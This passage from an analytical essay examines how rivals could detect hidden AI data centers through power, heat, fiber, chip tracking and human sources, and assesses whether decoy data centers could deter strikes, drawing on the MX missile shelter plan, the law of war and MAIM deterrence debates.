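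Training a large model produces a more distinctive pattern within the steady load. Thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then wait while they exchange results or save a copy of the model. Power use drops during each pause and jumps when the chips resume. Meta's engineers, who trained the Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, reported in 2024 that these swings could reach tens of megawatts.

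An outsider could see these swings only by measuring the right power line many times per second, because hourly records average them out. The swings also strain the grid, which gives operators a reason besides concealment to smooth them with batteries or filler calculations. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be difficult to classify a chip's work from its power use if a government were trying to hide it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are slightly more hopeful that such measurements could distinguish training from everyday use, but find them too coarse to verify an agreement. Both studies consider monitoring inside the data center, which gives much better data than a rival outside the fence could expect to get.

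### Fiber and encrypted traffic

Data centers need optical fiber to reach users and other sites. Laying it requires trenches, access covers and permission to dig along roads or railways, so a rival can sometimes reconstruct the route from images and public records. But the rival can't see the buried cable or tell from its route how much data it carries. Ordinary offices and factories have fiber connections too. An underwater data center would leave a clearer trail because it needs a cable for power as well as data. Teague and colleagues estimate that only 20 to 30 ships worldwide can lay suitable power cables, and commercial ships broadcast their positions.

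Most of the traffic from training never leaves the site. The chips constantly send one another corrections to the model, over cables a few meters to roughly 50 meters long in the first layers of the network. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an outsider can't see this exchange. The external traffic is occasional transfers such as datasets, software updates and saved copies of the model, and an operator could eliminate these too by disconnecting the training network from the internet.

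External links matter more when a developer spreads one training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart note that Google trained Gemini Ultra this way. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and each site must send a two-byte correction for every one, or 2 terabytes. Sending that after every 10-second training step takes a link of 1.6 terabits per second, which few ordinary customers would need. But researchers are developing methods that exchange corrections less often. If the sites exchange them once every 500 steps, the average falls to 3.2 gigabits per second, which could easily pass for normal business traffic.

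Encryption hides the content of this traffic, including the model, the training data and any direct evidence of what the chips are doing, but not necessarily which sites are communicating, when, or how much they send. A rival who taps the cable could look for regular bursts between two data centers, but operators can hide those bursts by filling the link with meaningless data to keep the flow constant.

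Public evidence on all this is very thin. There seems to be no published test in which an outsider identified a training run from encrypted traffic between real data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss intercepted communications only in general terms and don't estimate the smallest site that such intercepts could reveal. Intelligence agencies may be able to do much more, but they don't publish their results.

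### Chips, suppliers and people

Some of the most useful evidence comes from outside the data center. Only a few companies make the essential parts of advanced AI chips, so a government can try to follow the chips from the factory to the buyer. Koopmanschap and Barten use an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, 15.7 million (78%) of which can be traced to the company that owns them. They believe researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A secret cluster could hardly be larger than that, but this limit isn't reassuring, since 100,000 H100s are enough for a very large training run. A rival that knows who owns the chips also still has to find out which building they are in.

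Customs records could show a sudden rise in imports of chips, servers or cooling equipment. Wasil and colleagues recommend checking them along with large payments, but give no figures for how often this would work. Customs codes are likely to be too broad in some cases, as with the single code that covered both inflatable decoys and swimming pools. Buyers can also avoid notice by using shell companies, older chips or domestically made chips. Suppliers of generators, transformers and cooling units may know more than customs officers because they deliver to a specific address. Some companies disclose such details themselves. Crusoe, a company developing the Abilene site, gave its power capacity and number of chips in a 2024 report.

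A large AI project also involves many people who could talk. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three AI models:

| Model | Developer | Named contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 287 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 529 |
| Gemini | Google DeepMind | 1,254 |

The developers define "contributor" differently, and the lists probably leave out construction crews, maintenance workers and suppliers' employees. Large clusters need maintenance staff nearby because hardware fails often. Meta's 54-day training run for Llama 3 had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours.

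In a RAND working paper, Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence as three separate ways to verify an agreement. They consider satellite images, public sources and supplier information only supplementary, because a determined government could evade them. But they concede that the value of human sources is uncertain too. A government could restrict the secret to a few trusted people and watch them closely, and AI may reduce the number of engineers a project needs. Interviews also require the other side's consent, so a rival acting alone would have to rely on spies and defectors.

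Breaking into a computer network may be the most revealing remote method. An intruder who reached the right systems could read an inventory of the chips or a schedule of the jobs running on them, which no satellite can photograph. A builder's drawings or a utility's files could reveal the site's size, so the intruder might not have to reach the training network. Scher and Thiergart list cyber operations among the ways to find hidden computing, and Baker and colleagues include them under national intelligence. Neither study offers public evidence of how often such operations would succeed against a well-protected AI project.

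### Where the verification studies agree and differ

All the studies predict that large sites will be easier to find than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten work out what changes as a data center shrinks, using worldwide counts that Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling | Data centers with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
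| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as at hospitals and hotels | 1,325–30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary commercial air conditioning | 10,000–30,000 |

The first range is a 70% confidence interval and probably too low, because the count missed many company-owned and Chinese facilities. The middle range is what the other two leave possible. At 10 MW, the computing equipment fits in about 2,000 square meters. Cooling towers are unusual on a building that small. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings. A 0.1 MW site fits in a 12-meter shipping container and uses about as much power as an ordinary commercial customer, of which the United States has millions.

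Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centers above 10 MW that nobody is trying to hide. They base this on a single image classifier, which found every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. With so few small sites, the exact limit is very uncertain. A search would also flag some ordinary buildings by mistake. If a country has 50,000 large industrial buildings and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, analysts would have 500 false leads to check, possibly more than the number of real data centers in the country.

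Finding a data center is easier than showing that it is used for AI. Scher and Thiergart judge that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others, and may struggle to distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings. Epoch AI says that cooling units, generators and a substation identify an AI data center, but it is comparing AI data centers with warehouses and factories, and it usually starts with a tip about who is building there. Ordinary cloud data centers also have all three features. A very large or densely cooled site is more likely to be for AI, though not certain to be.

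The studies also differ on how well these methods would work against a government that is hiding its chips. Wasil and colleagues call infrared imaging "particularly promising" for finding concealed sites because the heat is hard to mask, though they acknowledge that an operator could pump it into a large body of water. Teague and colleagues found that a satellite would probably not detect an underwater data center's heat except in shallow, calm water. But they consider underwater sites less likely than underground ones or sites disguised as other industry, because a data center would be so difficult to build and maintain underwater.

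Scher and Thiergart are the most skeptical about searching for buildings. A government could split 100,000 chips among 20 sites of 5,000, each drawing about 6 MW, the same as 5,500 American homes. They think it could hide each site and would accept a training run that cost, say, 30% more. They therefore recommend tracking the chips from the factory onward. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other controls do, and they can't rule out a hidden site as large as 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

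This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the studies draw on one another and on the same 2023 estimates of data center numbers. None reports a trial in which one team hid a working data center and another tried to find it.

As chips improve, more computing power will also fit within the 10 MW limit. At the efficiency of Omaha's first building, 10 MW of IT power supports about 5,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 14,000 at the efficiency of the third, which opened about two years later.

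## Whether decoy data centers could work

Nobody appears to have built a decoy data center or published a serious proposal for one. Research on verifying AI agreements comes closest, but it deals with governments hiding real sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten say deliberate concealment has not been studied enough. Any judgment has to rest on what a rival can observe, rough costs, and an American plan from about 1980 to hide nuclear missiles among thousands of shelters.

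After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran struck three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*. A month later, another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai, and Iran declared 18 large technology companies legitimate military targets. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* adds that a strike on 11 March hit a data center linked to Bank Sepah in Tehran. These accounts mention harm to banking and other services, but not to AI training.

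### Four designs

Google's Omaha site is a convenient model for a decoy. Epoch AI estimates its IT power at 237 MW and its capital cost at $9.0 billion, or about $38 million per megawatt. Suppose the building, power supply and cooling account for $10 million of that, which is close to common industry estimates, and chips for most of the rest. Suppose also that a decoy's walls, roof and non-working outdoor equipment would cost $2 million per megawatt. The costs below are based on these assumptions, and the building times come from Omaha.

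| Design | Matches | Misses | Cost | Building time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty shell | Shape, construction work, visible cooling equipment | Heat, power use, traffic, staff, chips | $0.5 billion | 12–14 months |
| Shell with cooling and load banks | The above, plus heat and power use | Traffic, most staff, chips | $2.4 billion, plus power | 20 months, plus any wait for power |
| Working site of lower value | Heat, power use, some staff and traffic | Type of chips, sometimes layout and generators | $2.4 billion plus computers, less income | 20 months, plus any wait for power |
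| Many similar sites | Nearly everything visible from outside | Job records, key staff, traffic between sites | Little for existing sites, $9.0 billion for each new one | None for existing sites |

An empty shell could work as a decoy, at least for a while. Epoch AI inferred the opening date of Omaha's second building from its finished exterior, as it did for the first. It would probably have recorded the same date for an empty building with the same exterior. The decoy's builders would have to copy the order of construction as well as the result. In October 2025, for example, the third building had all its backup generators in place, but workers were still connecting them, and only two cooling towers had fans.

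A decoy data center is much harder to pass off as real once it is supposed to be running. SatVu presents its thermal image of a Texas bitcoin mine as evidence that the mine is running, not just built, according to *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026). If that claim holds up, a cold building with 237 MW of cooling equipment would look suspicious within weeks of its apparent opening.

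A decoy data center can imitate the heat of a real one with load banks, which turn electricity into heat. Data center builders normally use them to test power and cooling before the computers arrive, so a truckload of them at a new site wouldn't surprise anyone. During that testing, a real site is physically almost the same as the decoy.

The heated shell's main weakness is that a rival tracking chip purchases can compare the number of chips a company owns with the capacity of its sites. If the company has enough chips for two sites but four appear to be running at full power, the rival has reason to look for two fakes, though the comparison won't show which ones they are. The builder could run a few thousand real chips near the entrance for visitors and staff to see, but the company would still have too few chips for four sites.

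As a decoy, a cryptocurrency mine would have real computers and an income. Some American mines draw up to 500 MW, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, so a mine could match the power draw of a large AI data center. But a mine can stop when the power fails, so it normally has few backup generators, and it needs very little fiber capacity. An ordinary cloud data center has generators, fiber and many staff, but it uses less power for its floor area. Modern War Institute gives 5–15 kW for a conventional rack and more than 100 kW for an AI rack. At 10 kW each, 237 MW would supply 23,700 racks, compared with 2,370 at 100 kW. A rival that divided the power by the floor area would see the difference.

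An old AI data center may be the best decoy of this kind. From outside, a hall of old chips looks much like a hall of the latest ones. A developer that moves its most important work to a new site could keep the old one running routine tasks as a decoy, at almost no extra cost.

Spreading important work among many similar sites takes this further, since every site is real. The operator can also move the work between sites. A trillion-parameter model and the records needed to resume training take up about 14 terabytes if each parameter needs 14 bytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second link could carry that to another site in 19 minutes. Each site would need suitable chips, and the operator would have to send equally large dummy transfers to the other sites to hide the real one. There may not even be one important site, because Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let many data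 centers act as one.

Ordinary commercial sites also let in outsiders. In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, Shah and Feldman (2026) warn that American and Chinese companies lease space in the same buildings, where an attacker can walk in and plant a device. Protecting only the important site with extra guards and special equipment would make it stand out from the others. Protecting every site equally would preserve the disguise but cost far more.

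### The power bill for a second Omaha

Matching Omaha's heat for a year would take about 2.1 TWh of electricity (237 MW × 8,760 hours). At an assumed $50 per MWh, that would cost $104 million, or about 1% of the real site's capital cost. Running the pumps and fans might add a fifth. The load banks would cost about $24 million at an assumed $100 per kilowatt. Heat is therefore cheap compared with the building around the load banks, which costs more than 20 times as much as a year of electricity.

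An operator could save money by heating the shell only when a satellite passes. This would become less useful as satellites pass more often, and SatVu says a larger constellation could provide up to 20 visits a day, or one every 72 minutes on average. Anyone with the utility's records would also notice that the site drew power only when satellites passed.

The grid connection is probably a bigger obstacle than the electricity bill. Large new users often wait years for one, because the utility may have to build lines, substations or power plants first. Power that goes to load banks can't run chips. At the efficiency of Omaha's third building, 237 MW would support about 333,000 H100-equivalents. Suppose a company has $9.0 billion of equipment ready but no power for it, and the equipment loses its value evenly over five years. Each year of waiting then costs $1.8 billion, 17 times the decoy's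 electricity bill. Gas turbines on the site would avoid the wait, but they could power real chips too. The trade-off disappears only where power is abundant and chips are scarce, which could be the case in a country under export controls.

Even without that cost, the heated shell costs about a quarter as much as the real site, whereas the US Army's canvas tanks cost about a five-hundredth as much as a real tank. In the earlier example with ten surviving targets and ten weapons, decoys at this price would be worth buying under Hershaft's formula only if the attacker mistook at least 59% of them for real sites. The largest projects would be even harder to copy. Matching the heat of an 11-gigawatt Texas site mentioned by Modern War Institute would cost $4.8 billion a year.

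### The MX missile shelters

In 1979 the Carter administration chose a plan to protect 200 new MX nuclear missiles by hiding them among 4,600 concrete shelters in Nevada and Utah. According to *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a report to Congress by its Office of Technology Assessment, each missile would have had its own cluster of 23 shelters about a mile apart. A large truck would have moved the missile and 22 decoys around the cluster, so that Soviet planners would have to aim at every shelter.

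The decoys had to match the missile in every way that a sensor might detect. OTA lists ten groups of signatures: ground vibration and tilt, heat, sound, appearance, chemical traces, nuclear radiation, radar echo, gravity, magnetism and electromagnetic emissions. A decoy as heavy as the missile would tilt the ground and sway the truck in the same way. Metal inside it would fool a magnetic sensor, and recordings could imitate the cooling fans. Equipment at each occupied shelter would use 10–20 kW, so the plan called for dummy power loads at the empty ones. The 4,400 dummy loads would have drawn 44–88 MW in total, well under half of what one decoy of the Omaha site needs.

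People could also reveal where the missile was. After maintenance, the truck had to visit every shelter in the cluster and either leave the missile or pretend to, using the same equipment and taking the same time at each stop. Drivers who knew which stop was real had to avoid showing it in their behavior or conversation.

OTA found no physical reason why this couldn't work, but it regarded the task as the equivalent of a new technology. One signature that the engineers had overlooked could expose the whole force, and the United States might never learn that the Soviets had found it. A partial failure would also help the Soviets. If a sensor on the road in the middle of a cluster could distinguish a loaded truck from a decoy, it would show which half held the missile, halving the number of shelters to attack.

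The other problem was how many shelters to build. OTA thought the Soviets could have 7,000 warheads available for the shelters by 1990. If each had an 85% chance of destroying its target, they would destroy 5,950 shelters. To keep 100 missiles after that, the United States would have needed about 8,250 shelters and 360 missiles, at a cost of $62.4 billion over the system's life instead of $43.5 billion (in 1980 dollars). With the planned 4,600 shelters, only about 17 missiles would have survived. The Air Force had to decide this years before it could know how many warheads the Soviets would build.

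The Reagan administration doubted the plan from the start. In March 1981 its defense secretary set up a panel to review the options, according to the Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment*. In October the president dropped the shelters. Nobody tested the deception at full scale, so the plan is evidence of how much work it takes to match every signature, but not of whether the deception can succeed.

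The Air Force had an easier task than a data center operator in most respects. Its decoy was a sealed object in a locked shelter, with few people around it. A data center has hundreds of suppliers and workers, many of whom can see whether there are chips in the racks. The Air Force could also move the missile to restore secrecy after a leak. Of the four data center designs, only the group of similar sites can restore secrecy, by moving the computing work instead of the equipment.

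### How the rival attacks

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes escalating actions against a rival's AI project, from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. Decoys would be much more useful against some of these actions than others.

Decoy data centers would be close to useless against a rival that can strike every suspected site. In Ukraine, a wooden decoy launcher costs far less than the missile it draws, but a decoy data center would cost far more. One heated shell would cost $2.4 billion, enough to buy more than 360 Kalibr cruise missiles at the highest published price. A data center's cooling towers and substation also stand in the open. Decoys would help only if the rival had very few weapons that could reach the country. Even then, the rival might choose targets in a way that made the imitation irrelevant,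 as Iran did when it named companies.

Decoys work best against a rival that needs high confidence before acting. Suppose it will strike only if it is 90% sure which of two sites is real. It starts at 50%, then learns something three times as likely to be true of the real site as of the decoy, such as frequent visits by senior engineers. That raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. A second, independent clue of the same strength raises them to 9 to 1, which is 90%. Nine decoys instead of one would lower the starting odds to 1 to 9, but four such clues would still bring them to 9 to 1. Eight more decoys, costing about $19 billion, would therefore make the rival find only two more clues, and it would have years to find them because a data center stays in place.

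Attackers may also need less confidence when the stakes are higher. NATO's rules in Kosovo protected doubtful targets because hitting refugees was worse than missing a tank. A government that believes its rival is months from an unbeatable AI may fear missing the real site far more than hitting the wrong one. It could then attack both, and the decoy would double the number of sites hit without saving the project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes destroying data centers as a dramatic escalation from current relations between the United States and China, which is a reason to think governments would hesitate to attack any site, real or fake.

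Decoys offer little protection against sabotage and cyberattack. The examples in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* include poisoning training data on the internet and interfering with chip manufacturing, and neither requires the attacker to know where the data center is. An intruder in the developer's network can trace computing jobs to the real site, and a decoy that only runs load banks has no such jobs. A decoy might mislead a team sent to damage a substation, but a covert team that picks the wrong one can try again at less risk than a government that has launched missiles. Against these attackers, money would be better spent on security than on a fake building. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes sites with strictly separated systems and one-way data links, and says companies could build them with proven technology.

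### Ruses and danger to civilians

The law of war permits decoys. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions allows ruses of war and lists camouflage and decoys as examples. The United States never ratified the treaty but also treats ruses as lawful. The treaty forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing enemies by falsely inviting them to trust in a legal protection, for instance by pretending to be a civilian. A fake AI site is meant to draw attack, so it is hard to see how it could be perfidious. Painting a red cross on a real site would break a separate rule against misusing protective emblems.

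Danger to civilians is the harder legal question. Under the Protocol, defenders must avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, as far as they can. Whether a building full of load banks counts as a military objective is debatable, but a missile aimed at it would be just as dangerous to the neighbors. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend putting large AI data centers far from cities, and the same advice should apply to decoys. By Modern War Institute's count, two-thirds of planned American data centers are in rural areas, so a remote decoy wouldn't look odd.

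The MX plan shows how large the danger can be. OTA calculated that fallout from a Soviet attack on the shelters, nearly all of which would have been empty, could kill from fewer than 5 million to more than 20 million people, depending largely on the wind.

Using a working cloud site as bait is worse than using an empty building, because people work there and its customers may include hospitals and banks. Mixing military AI work into many commercial sites raises a similar problem. Attackers have to check their targets, and under the Protocol they must treat a normally civilian building as civilian when in doubt. A defender who relies on that doubt is using civilian services to protect military work. This is uncomfortably close to what the ban on human shields forbids, although that ban concerns people, not buildings. Mixing the work may also give the enemy an argument for treating every site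 in the group as a target.

These rules apply in armed conflict. In peacetime, the UN Charter forbids one country from bombing another's data centers, except in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval, and decoys don't change that.

### Would decoys make an attack less likely?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI rivals are heading for a standoff like the nuclear one, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. In their account, if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks), its rivals will sabotage the project, and each state holds back because it knows this. MAIM is a useful case for judging decoys because it depends on what rivals can see and destroy. Large AI sites are visible to satellites, and their argument depends on that visibility.

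Decoys could make a first strike less attractive. A government that attacks a rival's AI project risks war for little gain if the real work continues elsewhere. If it can't be sure of success, it has more reason to wait or negotiate. The MX shelters were based on the same reasoning. OTA suggested that building many shelters quickly might persuade the Soviets that adding warheads was pointless, but warned that a slower program might tempt them to add more warheads to stay ahead.

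But this argument is weaker for AI projects than for missile forces. Missiles that can survive an attack deter it because they can be used to retaliate, whereas an AI project that survives goes on to produce what its rival was trying to prevent. MAIM works only if such projects remain vulnerable. Decoys good enough to protect one would remove the threat that was supposed to restrain it, giving the rival a reason to attack before the decoys were ready. The rival would have time, since a building like Omaha's takes about 20 months to build. Burying data centers, which Hendrycks and colleagues also discuss, could create the same incentive.

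Decoys also make a country's AI program look bigger than it is. Omaha has about 199,000 H100-equivalents, and three convincing copies would raise the apparent total to nearly 800,000. This does little harm in a war, when the enemy is already attacking, but in peacetime it could cause the fear that leads to an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about the effect of rumors for this reason. A government afraid of sabotage would do better to look weaker, for example by disguising a real AI site as a bitcoin mine. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) predicts that states will spread disinformation to understate their progress.

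An AI Frontiers article is skeptical of MAIM even without decoys. Its main objection is that chips, computing power and data centers are poor guides to AI progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less infrastructure than competing American models. Progress may also come too fast for spies to follow, or from many laboratories at once. In the article's example, American officials see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. If each side expects the other to attack on such evidence, each has a reason to attack first.

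Other critics agree that a rival's AI progress would be hard to see. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the assumption that great powers will recognize the critical threshold before a rival crosses it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, objects in *Refining MAIM* that the red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor, and doubts that sabotage could stop progress. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into a decisive advantage, so threats of sabotage are likely whether or not anyone endorses them.

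If the reply is right, the critics' point counts heavily against decoys, because states will threaten each other based on poor evidence and a fake data center makes that evidence worse. If a rival instead ignores all data centers, real or fake, because it knows they are unreliable evidence, the decoy has no effect and the builder has wasted $2.4 billion.

Decoys would conflict more directly with verified agreements. The American–Soviet arms agreements of 1972 forbade deliberate concealment that interfered with verification, and an AI treaty would probably need a similar rule. A country with decoys would have to let inspectors in to find the load banks or refuse them entry, in which case the other side could presume a violation. Baker and colleagues note that this presumption is the practice in nuclear non-proliferation. Workers at the decoy sites would also have to keep the secret in interviews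 and not reveal it through whistleblower programs.

The MX planners wanted the Soviets to be able to count the missiles without learning where each one was, so the shelters had special view ports. GAO, Congress's auditors, judged the ports unnecessary in its 1981 review *The MX Weapon System*, because the main method of verification should already have prevented the United States from adding missiles undetected.

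Something similar might be possible for AI chips. Scher and Thiergart discuss chips that could report their own location, possibly only in general terms. The chips would first need better protection against tampering. A rival could then know how many chips a country had, and roughly where, without learning which building was used for the most important work. The country could keep that secret by spreading its chips among several real data centers, and still comply with an agreement. The count would expose fake data centers, since no chips would report from them.
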